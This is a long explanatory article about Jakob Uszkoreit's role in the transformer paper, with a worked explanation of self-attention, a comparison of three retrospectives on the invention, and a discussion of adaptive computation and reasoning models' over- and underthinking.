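# Jakob Uszkoreit in the Transformer Authors' Retrospectives (Financial Times 2023, Wired 2024, Nvidia GTC 2024)

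## The transformer paper, its eight authors and the three retrospectives

Jakob Uszkoreit is a computer scientist who helped invent the transformer, the neural network design that underlies today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design. He is listed fourth among its eight authors, who chose the order at random. The others are Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Llion Jones, Aidan Gomez, Łukasz Kaiser and Illia Polosukhin. They did the work at Google, and all eight had left by July 2023. In 2023 and 2024 they looked back on the paper as a group in three places: Madhumita Murgia's feature *Transformers* in the Financial Times (2023); Steven Levy's story in Wired in March 2024; and a panel on 20 March 2024 hosted by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia.

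Uszkoreit first came to Google as an intern in 2005. In a podcast interview, *Using AI to Take Bio Farther with Jakob Uszkoreit*, by Pande, Uszkoreit and Webb (2023), he said that of the projects on offer, the one that became Google Translate had by far the most interesting large-scale algorithm problems. According to the Financial Times, he worked for the company from 2008 to 2021. In 2012 he moved from translation to a team that wanted to answer users' questions directly on the search page, and from about 2014 he worked on self-attention, the transformer's central mechanism. In 2021 he and Rhiju Das of Stanford University founded Inceptive, a biotech company that designs RNA molecules with AI, and he became its chief executive.

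### How self-attention replaces word-by-word reading

When the group began, the leading systems for machine translation were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory, a list of numbers that it recomputes after each word from the previous memory and the new word, written hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). These steps must run in order. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so an RNN leaves most of that capacity idle. Vaswani and colleagues add that long sequences make the problem worse because fewer of them fit into the processor's memory at once.

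The other problem with RNNs is distance. Levy's example in Wired is a nineteen-word sentence that begins "Joe is a baseball player", mentions a good breakfast and a trip to the park, and ends with Joe getting "two hits". To interpret "hits", a model needs "baseball", the fourth word, so an RNN has to preserve that clue through fifteen updates of its memory, each of which mixes in something else. Long short-term memory (LSTM), then the leading form of RNN, has gates that control how much of the old memory survives each update. This helps, but the updates still come one after another. Such a network can in principle retain a word from any distance back, but Uszkoreit told Pande and colleagues that RNNs tend in practice to concentrate on what is nearby.

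The clue can also come after the word it explains. In *Transformer*, a 2017 post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit used the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". An RNN reading from left to right reaches "bank" before "river", and can determine its meaning only after processing every word between them.

Self-attention removes the chain. The network compares every word directly with every other word, however far apart they stand, and builds a new description of each word as a weighted mix of them all. Researchers had used attention before 2017, but nearly always as an addition to an RNN. The transformer's authors dropped the RNN and kept the attention, which they compute as

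Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word enters as a vector, a list of numbers. The network multiplies that vector by three tables of numbers, learned in training, to get three new vectors called a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys are used only to compare words, while the value is the content that one word can pass to another. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into matrices, one row per word, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of words, which is the dot product of one word's query with the other's key. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values for each word.

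Suppose the input is three words, "baseball", "breakfast" and "hits", and every vector has two numbers, so d = 2. Let the query for "hits" be (2, 0). In each value vector, let the first number stand for sport and the second for food.

| Word | Key | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseball | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 | (10, 0) |
| breakfast | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | (0, 10) |
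| hits | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 | (2, 0) |

The new vector for "hits" is 0.768 × (10, 0) + 0.045 × (0, 10) + 0.187 × (2, 0), or about (8.05, 0.45). One step of attention has raised its sport component from 2 to about 8. Nearly all of that comes from "baseball", and "breakfast" contributes almost nothing to the new vector. A dozen words between "baseball" and "hits" would have made no difference. The same matrix multiplication produces the rows for "baseball" and "breakfast" at the same time, because neither depends on the row for "hits". In a real model, training sets the numbers, and they don't have such neat labels.

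The authors divided by √d to keep the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size is √d. The 2017 model compared vectors of 64 numbers, which makes typical scores about 8 in size. The authors suspected that a softmax over scores so far apart puts almost all the weight on one word and leaves training with hardly any signal. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size down to about 1.

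The formula ignores word order, so each word would get the same new vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The transformer therefore adds to each word's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that marks its position. It also runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned tables, so one can follow grammar while another follows subject matter. The part of the model that reads the source sentence has six layers of this kind, so every sentence goes through six rounds of revision, whatever its length. In the interview with Pande, Uszkoreit said the transformer moves "not in input space, but in representation space", meaning that it covers the whole text at every step and changes how well it describes each word.

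The paper compares recurrent and self-attention layers for a text of n words and vectors of length d. The number of consecutive steps grows with n in a recurrent layer but is fixed in a self-attention layer. The total work is of the order n·d² for the recurrent layer and n²·d for self-attention. For Levy's nineteen words and the paper's vectors of 512 numbers, that is roughly 5 million operations against 185,000, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of words quadruples the comparisons in self-attention, so its advantage in total work shrinks as texts grow and reverses once n exceeds d.

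The transformer still generates its translation one word at a time, with each new word depending on those before it. The large time saving is in training, because the correct translation is already available and the model can process all its positions at once. At each position, a mask gives every later word a weight of zero.

Uszkoreit gave examples of a trained model using attention in this way. He reported that the English–French model linked "bank" to "river" in a single step. He also showed two sentences in which "it" refers to different nouns, an animal in one and a street in the other, whose genders differ in French. The transformer, unlike Google Translate at the time, translated both correctly, and its attention weights shifted to the right noun in each. He picked these examples to explain the idea, and they do not measure how often it works.

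### Three ways of looking back

Murgia's feature came out on 23 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT had brought transformers to public attention. Seven of the eight authors spoke to her, and she quotes every author except Kaiser, who by then worked at OpenAI. She writes as much about Google as about the invention, and presents the authors' departures as a case of the "innovator's dilemma", the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for the way leading firms lose ground to small newcomers. Uszkoreit appears in four quoted passages, one on the diversity of the team, one on the craft of making a model run well on its hardware, and two on Inceptive. The complaints about Google's slowness come from Gomez, Parmar, Shazeer and Vaswani, so Uszkoreit's appearance in the feature is not evidence that he agrees with its thesis.

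Levy talked to all eight authors for Wired as the paper neared its seventh anniversary, to "piece together the anatomy of a breakthrough". He starts with Uszkoreit and quotes him in about a dozen places, which makes this much the fullest of the three sources on him. Levy also brings in people from outside the group, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executives of Google and OpenAI, and a former colleague who had predicted that the idea would fail, so his account does not rely entirely on the authors' memories.

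Both articles consist of quotations that a journalist selected to tell a story of invention, and they seldom include the questions asked. They are good evidence of what Uszkoreit was willing to say about the transformer's origins but poor evidence of what he left unsaid, because an editor may have cut a remark or nobody may have raised the subject. The articles also rely on memory, and they differ on how Shazeer joined the project. In the Financial Times, he joins after overhearing Uszkoreit and Vaswani in a hallway. In Wired, he remembers passing Kaiser's desk and hearing Vaswani and an excited Parmar, and Uszkoreit is not in the scene. The two versions may describe different conversations, or one may have become tidier with retelling.

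The panel took place at GTC, Nvidia's conference in San Jose, California. Caulfield, in *NVIDIA GTC 2024*, had announced a fifty-minute session with all eight authors. Parmar could not attend, according to VentureBeat's *Attention is all you need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*, so seven joined Huang for the group's first such gathering. Huang asked what problem they had set out to solve, where the name came from, why they had founded their companies and what should come next. Fifty minutes among eight speakers is about six minutes each, and Huang used a good part of the time for an opening speech on the history of computing. Uszkoreit's answers are short, and in some he picks up or finishes a colleague's thought. No journalist edited his answers to fit a story, but he had little room to qualify anything, and in such a quick exchange it is hard to tell his own view from the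 group's.

The occasion was also a celebration. According to Nvidia's own report, Huang told the authors that a whole industry is grateful to them, and at the end he gave each a framed cover plate from one of the company's AI supercomputers. Nvidia had good reason to be pleased, because the authors had trained their 2017 models on eight of its processors, and the industry that grew out of the paper buys them in enormous numbers. It had also invested in two of the guests' companies. Archibald, in *How NVIDIA Fuels the AI Revolution With Investments in Game Changers*, lists Inceptive among the holdings of Nvidia's venture capital arm and Gomez's company, Cohere, among its corporate investments. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Nvidia had joined the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in the $100 million that Inceptive raised that year. Pande, who interviewed Uszkoreit for the podcast, is a partner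 at Andreessen Horowitz. On the panel, then, Uszkoreit talked about his company's purpose to Huang, whose own company had invested in it and who was unlikely to press him on it, though none of this suggests that anyone told Uszkoreit what to say.

BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, carries a long translated transcript of the stage discussion, with five answers under Uszkoreit's name, but its speaker labels are unreliable. A passage on "biological software", Uszkoreit's phrase for what Inceptive makes, is attributed to Llion Jones. An answer about robots and lab workers in Palo Alto, where Inceptive is based, is attributed to Gomez, whose company is in Toronto. Both are almost certainly Uszkoreit's, and an answer labelled as his may likewise be someone else's. NVIDIA's English report is a safer source for his exact words, but it quotes him only once, on how much computing effort a problem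 deserves.

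## How Uszkoreit recalls the invention and Google's delay in using it

Uszkoreit's account of the invention in Wired begins with Apple's announcement of its voice assistant, Siri. Google's managers feared that people would ask Siri questions instead of searching, and they took a sudden interest in Uszkoreit's team, which was already working on direct answers. "It was a false panic," he told Levy. He describes the methods his team used, mostly LSTMs, as "basically Band-Aids" that never got the right things to work at scale.

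At GTC, according to BlockTempo's transcript, Uszkoreit recalled that Google produced training data far faster than its most advanced architectures could learn from it. Simpler networks, which took in short runs of neighbouring words called n-grams, usually beat them because they trained faster. If an LSTM gets through a million examples a day and a simple network gets through fifty million, the simple network can learn less from each example and still perform better. A replacement for the LSTM therefore had to be quick to train as well as good with language. BlockTempo sometimes attributes remarks to the wrong author, but this one fits the job Uszkoreit had and the kind of model he went on to build.

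His candidate, from about 2014, was self-attention without recurrence. "People raised their eyebrows," he told Levy, because the idea threw out the existing architectures. His father, the computational linguist Hans Uszkoreit, also doubted it, and the two argued about it over dinner. Levy doesn't give the father's reasons, but one ground for doubt is that attention by itself ignores word order.

### The first test, in 2016

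Uszkoreit persuaded a few colleagues to try the idea on a small problem. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) trained a network to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes Bob, who is in his room but can't sleep because of thunder and lightning. "Bob is awake" follows from it, and "It is sunny outside" contradicts it. They argued that a model can classify both pairs by matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" and "thunder and lightning" with "sunny", without building up the meaning of the whole first sentence.

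Their network first scores every word of one sentence against every word of the other and uses the scores to form, for each word, a weighted mix of the words that match it best. A small network then compares each word with its mix. Finally, the model adds up the comparisons and picks one of the three answers. To get the scores, a small network F processes each word separately, and the score for words a and b is the dot product F(a)·F(b). Two sentences of twenty words each therefore need 40 runs of F, rather than the 400 needed to process each pair separately. All of this can run in parallel.

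On a standard collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, this model classified 86.3% of the test pairs correctly with 382,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The best earlier model, built on an LSTM, had the same accuracy with 3.4 million. Parikh and colleagues then added self-attention, which let the words within each sentence attend to one another, and reached 86.8% with 582,000 parameters.

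That result supports Uszkoreit's argument about efficiency, but self-attention added only half a percentage point, or about 50 of the 9,824 test pairs. The model relied mostly on attention between the two sentences. It also failed where its critics might have expected. Given horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, it accepted that "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog", which an LSTM-based rival got right. Uszkoreit cannot claim attention within a sentence as his own idea, since he and his co-authors credit it to Cheng and colleagues, who had added it to an LSTM that same year. His bolder idea was that attention could work without the LSTM.

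His co-authors were content with the method as it was. Uszkoreit says they went on to use it in Google's search and later its advertising. He calls this an amazing success, but says "I didn't want to leave it there". The sentences in the test were all shorter than 80 words, and he thought self-attention could handle much bigger tasks.

### The plateau and the conversation Shazeer overheard

At lunch in 2016, Polosukhin complained to Uszkoreit that answers on the search page had to arrive within milliseconds, and Uszkoreit suggested self-attention. Vaswani joined them, and the three wrote a design document titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". Uszkoreit told Levy that they chose the name at the start, partly because the mechanism transforms its input and partly because he had owned two Transformer toys as a child. The phrase "various tasks" is evidence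 that the group was thinking beyond translation before it had a working model.

The group still started with translation. Parmar, Jones, Kaiser and Gomez joined, and the group soon had a model about as good as the best LSTMs, though Uszkoreit acknowledges that "it wasn't better". According to Levy, the group was stuck at that level until Shazeer heard about the project and wrote his own version of the code, which worked much better.

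The Financial Times and Wired disagree about when Shazeer walked past, as well as who was talking. Murgia, in the Financial Times, puts the hallway scene in early 2017, when Uszkoreit and Vaswani are working only with Polosukhin and have early prototypes that work on English and German. The chance meeting turns their idea into a larger collaboration, which Shazeer helps to found. In Wired, the scene takes place near Kaiser's desk after most of the others have joined and progress has stalled, and Shazeer rescues the project.

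Shazeer told the story again at GTC. In BlockTempo's transcript, he recalls unnamed colleagues discussing whether to replace RNNs with convolutions or with attention, so this third version doesn't settle where the conversation took place or who was in it. (A convolutional network combines each word with its near neighbours, layer by layer.) His account suggests that the group hadn't yet agreed to use attention alone, which fits what two others said on the panel. Vaswani recalled that the group had added convolutions to a bare design and later taken them out. NVIDIA quotes Jones as saying they had removed parts "just to see how much worse it would get", and he said they were surprised to find that the model improved. Uszkoreit had proposed attention alone from the beginning, but the group seems to have been convinced by its own experiments.

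### Checking his memory against the 2017 paper

The best written evidence on who did what is a footnote on the paper's first page, written before any of the authors was famous. Vaswani and colleagues state there that Uszkoreit "proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention" and started the effort to evaluate the idea, which confirms the central claim in his account. They credit Vaswani and Polosukhin with designing and building the first transformer models, and Shazeer with scaling the attention scores, using several attention heads and the method for marking word positions.

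The Wired story and the paper's footnote differ slightly on who deserves credit for the code. In Wired, Levy attributes the breakthrough to Shazeer's rewrite. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) says that Kaiser and Gomez spent "countless long days" on tensor2tensor, a new codebase that replaced the old one, "greatly improving results". Both accounts can be true if Shazeer's improvements went into tensor2tensor or were developed alongside it. But someone who read only the Wired story would give Kaiser and Gomez too little credit.

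The size of the gain is easier to check. "Attention Is All You Need" reports it in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The figures below are for single models and include the paper's estimate of the computing used to train each.

| Model | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Operations, German | Operations, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
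| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts (Shazeer and others) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On the German translation task, the base model trained for twelve hours on eight graphics processors and beat every earlier system, using about a third of the computing that ConvS2S had needed. The big model trained for three and a half days and beat the previous best score by more than two points, even counting ensembles, which pool the outputs of several models. It used as much computing as Google's LSTM system had for German, but for French it used only about a fifth as much as its nearest rival. The base model did worse in French than all the others in the table.

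The paper gives its record French score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. The lower score would still be the best for a single model but would fall short of the best ensemble's 41.29. Parmar told Levy that the French numbers arrived about five minutes before the group submitted the paper and that scores kept improving, so one of the two figures may be older.

### Skill, a mixed team and luck

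Uszkoreit credits skilled implementation as well as the idea. He told Levy that mechanisms like self-attention need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced "magicians", "to even show any signs of life". He calls the hardware craft he described to the Financial Times "black magic tricks".

"Attention Is All You Need" offers a way to test this, because it also reports scores for variants of the base model with one thing changed. The base model scored 25.8 on the development set, a separate set of English–German sentences. It lost 0.9 points with one attention head instead of eight, 1.2 without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and 0.5 without label smoothing, which discourages the model from giving too much probability to any one word. Together these losses come to 2.6 points, almost exactly the base model's lead over Google's LSTM system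 on the German test. The match is partly a coincidence, since such losses don't simply add up and the two sets of sentences differ. Still, it makes Uszkoreit's memory of the plateau quite believable, because a transformer without a few of these details could well have scored about the same as an LSTM. Other choices hardly mattered. Replacing Shazeer's fixed position markers with learned ones changed the score by 0.1.

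The team published no comparison of the old code with the new, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of the gain came from Shazeer's changes.

Uszkoreit also credits the diversity of the group, in the Financial Times, and luck, in Wired. He told Levy that innovation takes people who are very excited about something at the right time in their lives, who enjoy the work and have the right problem, "and you're lucky". The paper's footnote partly supports the point about diversity, since it credits different people with the proposal, the first models, the attention heads and the software. It is harder to know whether their varied backgrounds helped, because there was no more uniform team to compare them with. The case for luck is better. Vaswani and colleagues list three other designs that aimed to reduce step-by-step computation, all of them convolutional, and Kaiser had worked on one.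 Several groups had seen the same bottleneck, and this one happened to have both the right replacement and the people who could make it work.

### Could Google have had GPT-3 in 2019?

In Wired, Uszkoreit says it was "pretty evident to us that transformers could do really magical things". He thinks Google could realistically have had GPT-3 or even GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models that led to ChatGPT, "probably in 2019, maybe 2020". For him, the question is why Google did nothing with what it had seen.

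The group's writing from 2017 supports the first part only loosely. In his blog post that August, Uszkoreit was "very excited" about the transformer's potential and reported that the group was already applying it to images and video. "Attention Is All You Need" describes similar plans. Neither contains a forecast that a much larger model trained on ordinary text would learn to answer questions, write essays and program. Shazeer came closer to foreseeing this, but not everyone in the group shared his view. At GTC he recalled noticing from about 2015 that language models grew more capable as they grew larger. Kaiser, a co-author, told Levy that around the time of the paper Shazeer urged Google's executives to scrap the search index and train a huge transformer instead, which Kaiser thought was ridiculous.

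The second part can be tested against the models that companies actually built.

| Model | Company | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2022 | undisclosed |

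Of the models in the table that existed in October 2019, Google's T5 was the largest. OpenAI estimated in its GPT-3 paper that T5 took about 3.3 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a tenth of GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. T5 processed about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, more than three times as many as GPT-3, so Google wasn't short of text.

The chatbot Meena is even better evidence. Google trained it for thirty days on 1,024 of its own AI chips. If those chips ran at a third of their top speed, which is normal for such work, they did about 1.1 × 10²³ operations and could have done the computation needed to train GPT-3 in about twelve weeks. Google therefore had the hardware, data and architecture for a model of GPT-3's class by the start of 2020, and probably some months earlier. But it had not decided to use them for a single model more than a hundred times the size of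 GPT-2, and no one had yet shown that such a model would be worth building. Hayles writes in *Inside the Mind of an AI* that the transformer's full potential became visible only with GPT-3 and similar programs, which is surely right for most people outside the laboratories.

Uszkoreit's date for GPT-3 is plausible, but his date for GPT-3.5 is optimistic and much less well supported. GPT-3.5 took more than enlarging GPT-3, because OpenAI also trained it on code and on human judgments of its answers so that it would follow instructions. OpenAI researchers had published work on learning from human preferences as early as 2017, but the company didn't turn it into a widely useful product until 2022. Google might have moved faster with a two-year start, but it would have had to do that research too.

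### Why Google waited

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Levy the simplest explanation for Google's delay, saying he didn't think anyone there realised what the paper meant when it came out. Uszkoreit's remark directly contradicts this, and Shazeer's proposal about the search index is further evidence against it. Altman was also describing a rival company from the outside.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued to Levy that letting someone else go first had helped Google, because it could do more once people had seen how such a product works. This may be true in hindsight, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what Google decided in 2019 or 2020, when nobody knew that ChatGPT was coming or how the public would respond to it. Google opened its own chatbot to the public in March 2023, some weeks after O'Brien (2023) reported on its efforts to catch up in *Google's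 scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*.

Gomez blamed the company itself. "They weren't modernizing," he told the Financial Times, and they weren't adopting the technology. Parmar also complained there that Google was slow. Taken literally, Gomez's charge goes too far, because Google published BERT, a transformer that interprets text, in 2018 and began using it in search a year later. But BERT improved an existing product, while a chatbot that answers questions outright could have replaced some of the searches beside which Google sells advertising. The charge of slowness is much more convincing for chatbots. This explanation also fits best with Uszkoreit's claim, because if it is right, Google had the means and didn't use them.

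In Wired, Uszkoreit doesn't choose between these explanations. He asks why Google failed to act on what it had seen and says "the answer is tricky", and Levy quotes nothing more from him on the point.

Caution about harm was one reason Google gave at the time. When it announced Meena in January 2020, it said it was holding back a public demonstration because of difficulties with safety and bias. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 a year earlier for fear of misuse but released it nine months later, so this worry alone can't explain the difference between the two companies. When Uszkoreit discussed the delay with Levy, he treated it as a missed opportunity and didn't mention safety or bias.

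## What he said in 2024 about where AI should go next

At GTC in March 2024, Uszkoreit said future models should spend "the right amount of effort and ultimately energy" on each problem. According to NVIDIA's report, he warned against spending too much on an easy problem or too little on a hard one. In BlockTempo's transcript, he is replying to a colleague who had complained that current models waste computing, and he says that how computing is divided between problems matters more than the total. Researchers call this approach adaptive computation, which means letting a model use more computing on harder problems.

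### Why "2 + 2" costs as much as a hard question

A standard transformer cannot adjust its computation in this way. For each token, it uses every parameter about once, multiplying a number by the parameter and adding the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters does about 2N operations per token. According to BlockTempo, Shazeer used the same ratio at GTC when he estimated that a model with 500 billion parameters does a trillion operations per token. The 2N estimate leaves out the comparisons between words in self-attention, which grow with the length of the text but not with its difficulty.

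The panel's example of waste was the sum 2 + 2. If a model has a trillion parameters and "2+2=" makes four tokens, the model does 4 × 2 × 10¹² = 8 × 10¹² operations to produce "4", while a calculator does one addition. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI processor at the time of the panel, does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so the sum would take it at least 8 milliseconds and 5.6 joules. A solar-powered pocket calculator runs on less than a thousandth of a watt, so even if it took a full second, it would use less than a five-thousandth of the energy. The transformer would do exactly as many operations for any four tokens from a quantum physics exam as for "2+2=".

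Many large models reduce computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time, which would bring the sum down to roughly 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations. That is thirty times less computation, but easy and hard tokens still take the same amount.

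The group agreed that a sum like 2 + 2 belongs on a calculator, and in BlockTempo's transcript Shazeer adds that AI systems are clever enough to use one themselves. But the model still has to read the question and write an instruction to the calculator, which takes more tokens than writing "4". A calculator is useful for multiplying two ten-digit numbers, where the model might make a mistake. For 2 + 2, it saves compute only if the question first goes to a system that uses less compute than the large model.

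Shazeer was also less worried about the total amount of computing. He thought models were still too small and too cheap, at about a dollar per million tokens, or a hundredth of the price per token of a paperback. At that rate, the five tokens of "2+2=4" cost half a thousandth of a cent. His argument is compatible with Uszkoreit's, since someone who thinks hard problems get too little computing may well want to use more of it overall.

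### The Universal Transformer of 2018

Uszkoreit had worked on this problem six years earlier. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018), which he and Kaiser co-wrote, proposed a transformer that can stop computing at a different step for each word. The Universal Transformer applies one set of parameters repeatedly, whereas the original transformer has separate parameters for each layer. Engineers can fix the number of repetitions in advance or let the model set it for each position in the text (Google Research, *Moving Beyond Translation with the Universal Transformer*).

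The group wanted to make the transformer more capable as well as to direct its computation. Some tasks require a model to handle the items of a list strictly one after another. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a standard transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, cannot process the list correctly if it is too long, because the model runs out of consecutive steps. A model that can repeat its layer as often as the input requires does not have this limit.

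Alex Graves devised the stopping rule in 2016 for recurrent networks. After each revision of a word, the model uses the word's current vector to compute a number between 0 and 1, called a halting probability. It adds up these numbers and stops revising the word once the total passes a threshold just below one. If the threshold is 0.99 and a word's halting probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the word stops after three revisions. The model then copies the word's vector forward unchanged, so that other words can still use it, until every word has stopped or the model reaches a maximum number of steps.

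The same numbers control how strongly each revision changes the vector. In this example the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, because the last step gets only what is left to bring the total to one. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), this remainder lets the network learn when to stop. A yes-or-no choice between stopping and continuing would give training nothing to adjust by small amounts.

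Dehghani and colleagues tested the design on bAbI, a set of twenty kinds of question about very short stories. In one story, Mary goes to the bathroom, picks up an apple there and drops it. The question "Where is the apple?" requires two of these facts. The model took an average of 2.3 steps per position on tasks that required one fact, 3.1 on tasks that required two and 3.8 on tasks that required three. The model was never given the number of facts required, so this is quite good evidence that it used more steps on harder questions.

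Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from repeating one layer rather than from stopping early. With one model trained on all twenty tasks, the standard transformer got 22.1% of answers wrong, the Universal Transformer with a fixed number of steps got 0.47% wrong, and the version that could stop early got 0.29% wrong. These figures are from the best of ten training runs. The version that could stop early averaged 1.12% over all ten.

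Halting helped more on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The halting model took 8.2 steps on average and had a perplexity of 142, a measure that is lower when a model gives the right word a higher probability. Models fixed at eight and nine steps scored 202 and 239, so the advantage didn't come just from extra steps. But the eight-step model guessed the exact word slightly more often (21% against 19%), and halting made translation results slightly worse.

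Later researchers often kept the shared parameters and dropped the halting. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* quotes the developers of PonderNet, a 2021 alternative, who called Graves's method "notably unstable" and sensitive to how its designers balance accuracy against computation. Interest revived in 2025 and 2026, but in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) still thought it unclear whether such models give harder tokens more computation. Most earlier tests used ordinary text, where nobody can observe how hard a single token is. The bAbI result is a partial exception, since the number of facts gives at least a rough measure of a whole question's difficulty.

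### Reasoning models and the choice of effort

BlockTempo also attributes to Uszkoreit a forecast that reasoning would be the next step. It may be his, but the transcript's speaker labels are too unreliable to confirm this, and NVIDIA's English report doesn't include the remark. Medical Design Sourcing's notice of the panel, *From AI transformers to computer-based reasoning to rethinking drug design*, mentions reasoning in its title but doesn't connect it with any speaker. The group did discuss reasoning, and in BlockTempo's version Kaiser and Polosukhin also talk about it. Uszkoreit's remark about effort is reliably attributed to him, and it is more useful to test because it specifies what a good model should do.

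Six months after the panel, in September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train such a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Each token still takes about 2N operations, but the number of tokens can vary with the problem. A question that uses 10,000 tokens takes about a hundred times as much computation as one that uses 100. Writing more tokens also lets the model exceed the limit on consecutive steps, because it passes each token it has written back through all its layers. The Universal Transformer repeats its work inside the network instead of by writing text.

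By early 2025, OpenAI let customers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, and Anthropic let developers limit the number of tokens its model used for thinking. Such manual settings only partly meet Uszkoreit's aim, because the person choosing them has to guess how hard the question is. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, included a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

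None of this made AI use less computing overall. At the next GTC, in March 2025, Huang said that reasoning models needed about ten times as many tokens. Lockwood (2025), in *GTC 2025 recap*, thought such multiples were made up, and Huang's company sells the processors. But there is no doubt that reasoning models use more computing, and this is consistent with Uszkoreit's remark, which was about dividing computing well.

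*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has since tested how well 33 models match computation to difficulty, using simple queries from 72 fields and a separate set of hard reasoning problems. No model did well on both sets. Reasoning models often used hundreds of tokens on the simplest queries without giving better answers, while models without reasoning used too little computation on the hard problems.

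Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured the excess more directly. They cut off a model's reasoning at many points and had it answer sixteen times from each point to see how accuracy changed as the reasoning got longer. Across six open models, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy ended 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

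| Test | Tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

The extra thinking was mostly wasteful on MATH-500, but it also did harm on the science questions. The losses are probably overstated, because Guan and colleagues picked each peak in hindsight from many noisy measurements, and the highest will often be high by luck. The models also date from 2025 and have at most about 33 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may regulate their thinking better. Still, all six models showed the same pattern. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also describes models that reach a correct answer early and then reason their way to a wrong one, mostly through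 logical errors or misread images.

The right amount of thinking varies between problems. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best length on MATH-500 ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest, so any single setting would be badly wrong for some problems. It also varies between attempts at the same question. When Guan and colleagues ran the same model on the same question sixteen times, the share of thinking that was wasted differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts. This favours deciding when to stop while working, as the Universal Transformer did, over setting a budget beforehand.

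It is harder to detect when a model reasons too little about a hard problem, because it can write a great deal without following any one idea far enough. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. They called this "underthinking" because the models abandoned approaches too early. The comparison doesn't prove that switching caused the errors, because hard questions would produce more switching and more errors. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that models tend to write disproportionately long chains for simple problems and reason inadequately about complex ones.

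More effort doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports on tests of whether models can work out what other people believe. Raising the effort setting made no significant difference on the simpler tests, and long reasoning hurt performance on the most complex ones. These results are consistent with Uszkoreit's principle, because the right amount of effort can be small even when a problem is hard. But a model that thinks longer whenever a question looks difficult would not follow that principle.

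### Would something replace the transformer?

In the panel's best-known exchange, Uszkoreit's colleague Gomez said that "the world needs something better than the transformer" and that he thought everyone on stage hoped for a successor. Jones, another colleague, replied that a successor would have to be "clearly, obviously better", because a slight improvement would not get a whole industry to switch. He thought the transformer had probably already lost its technical lead but remained in use anyway. Gomez told VentureBeat afterwards that he wanted a successor ten times better. He said that long texts took too much computation to process, and that models could share parameters between their parts much more often, which might make them ten times smaller.

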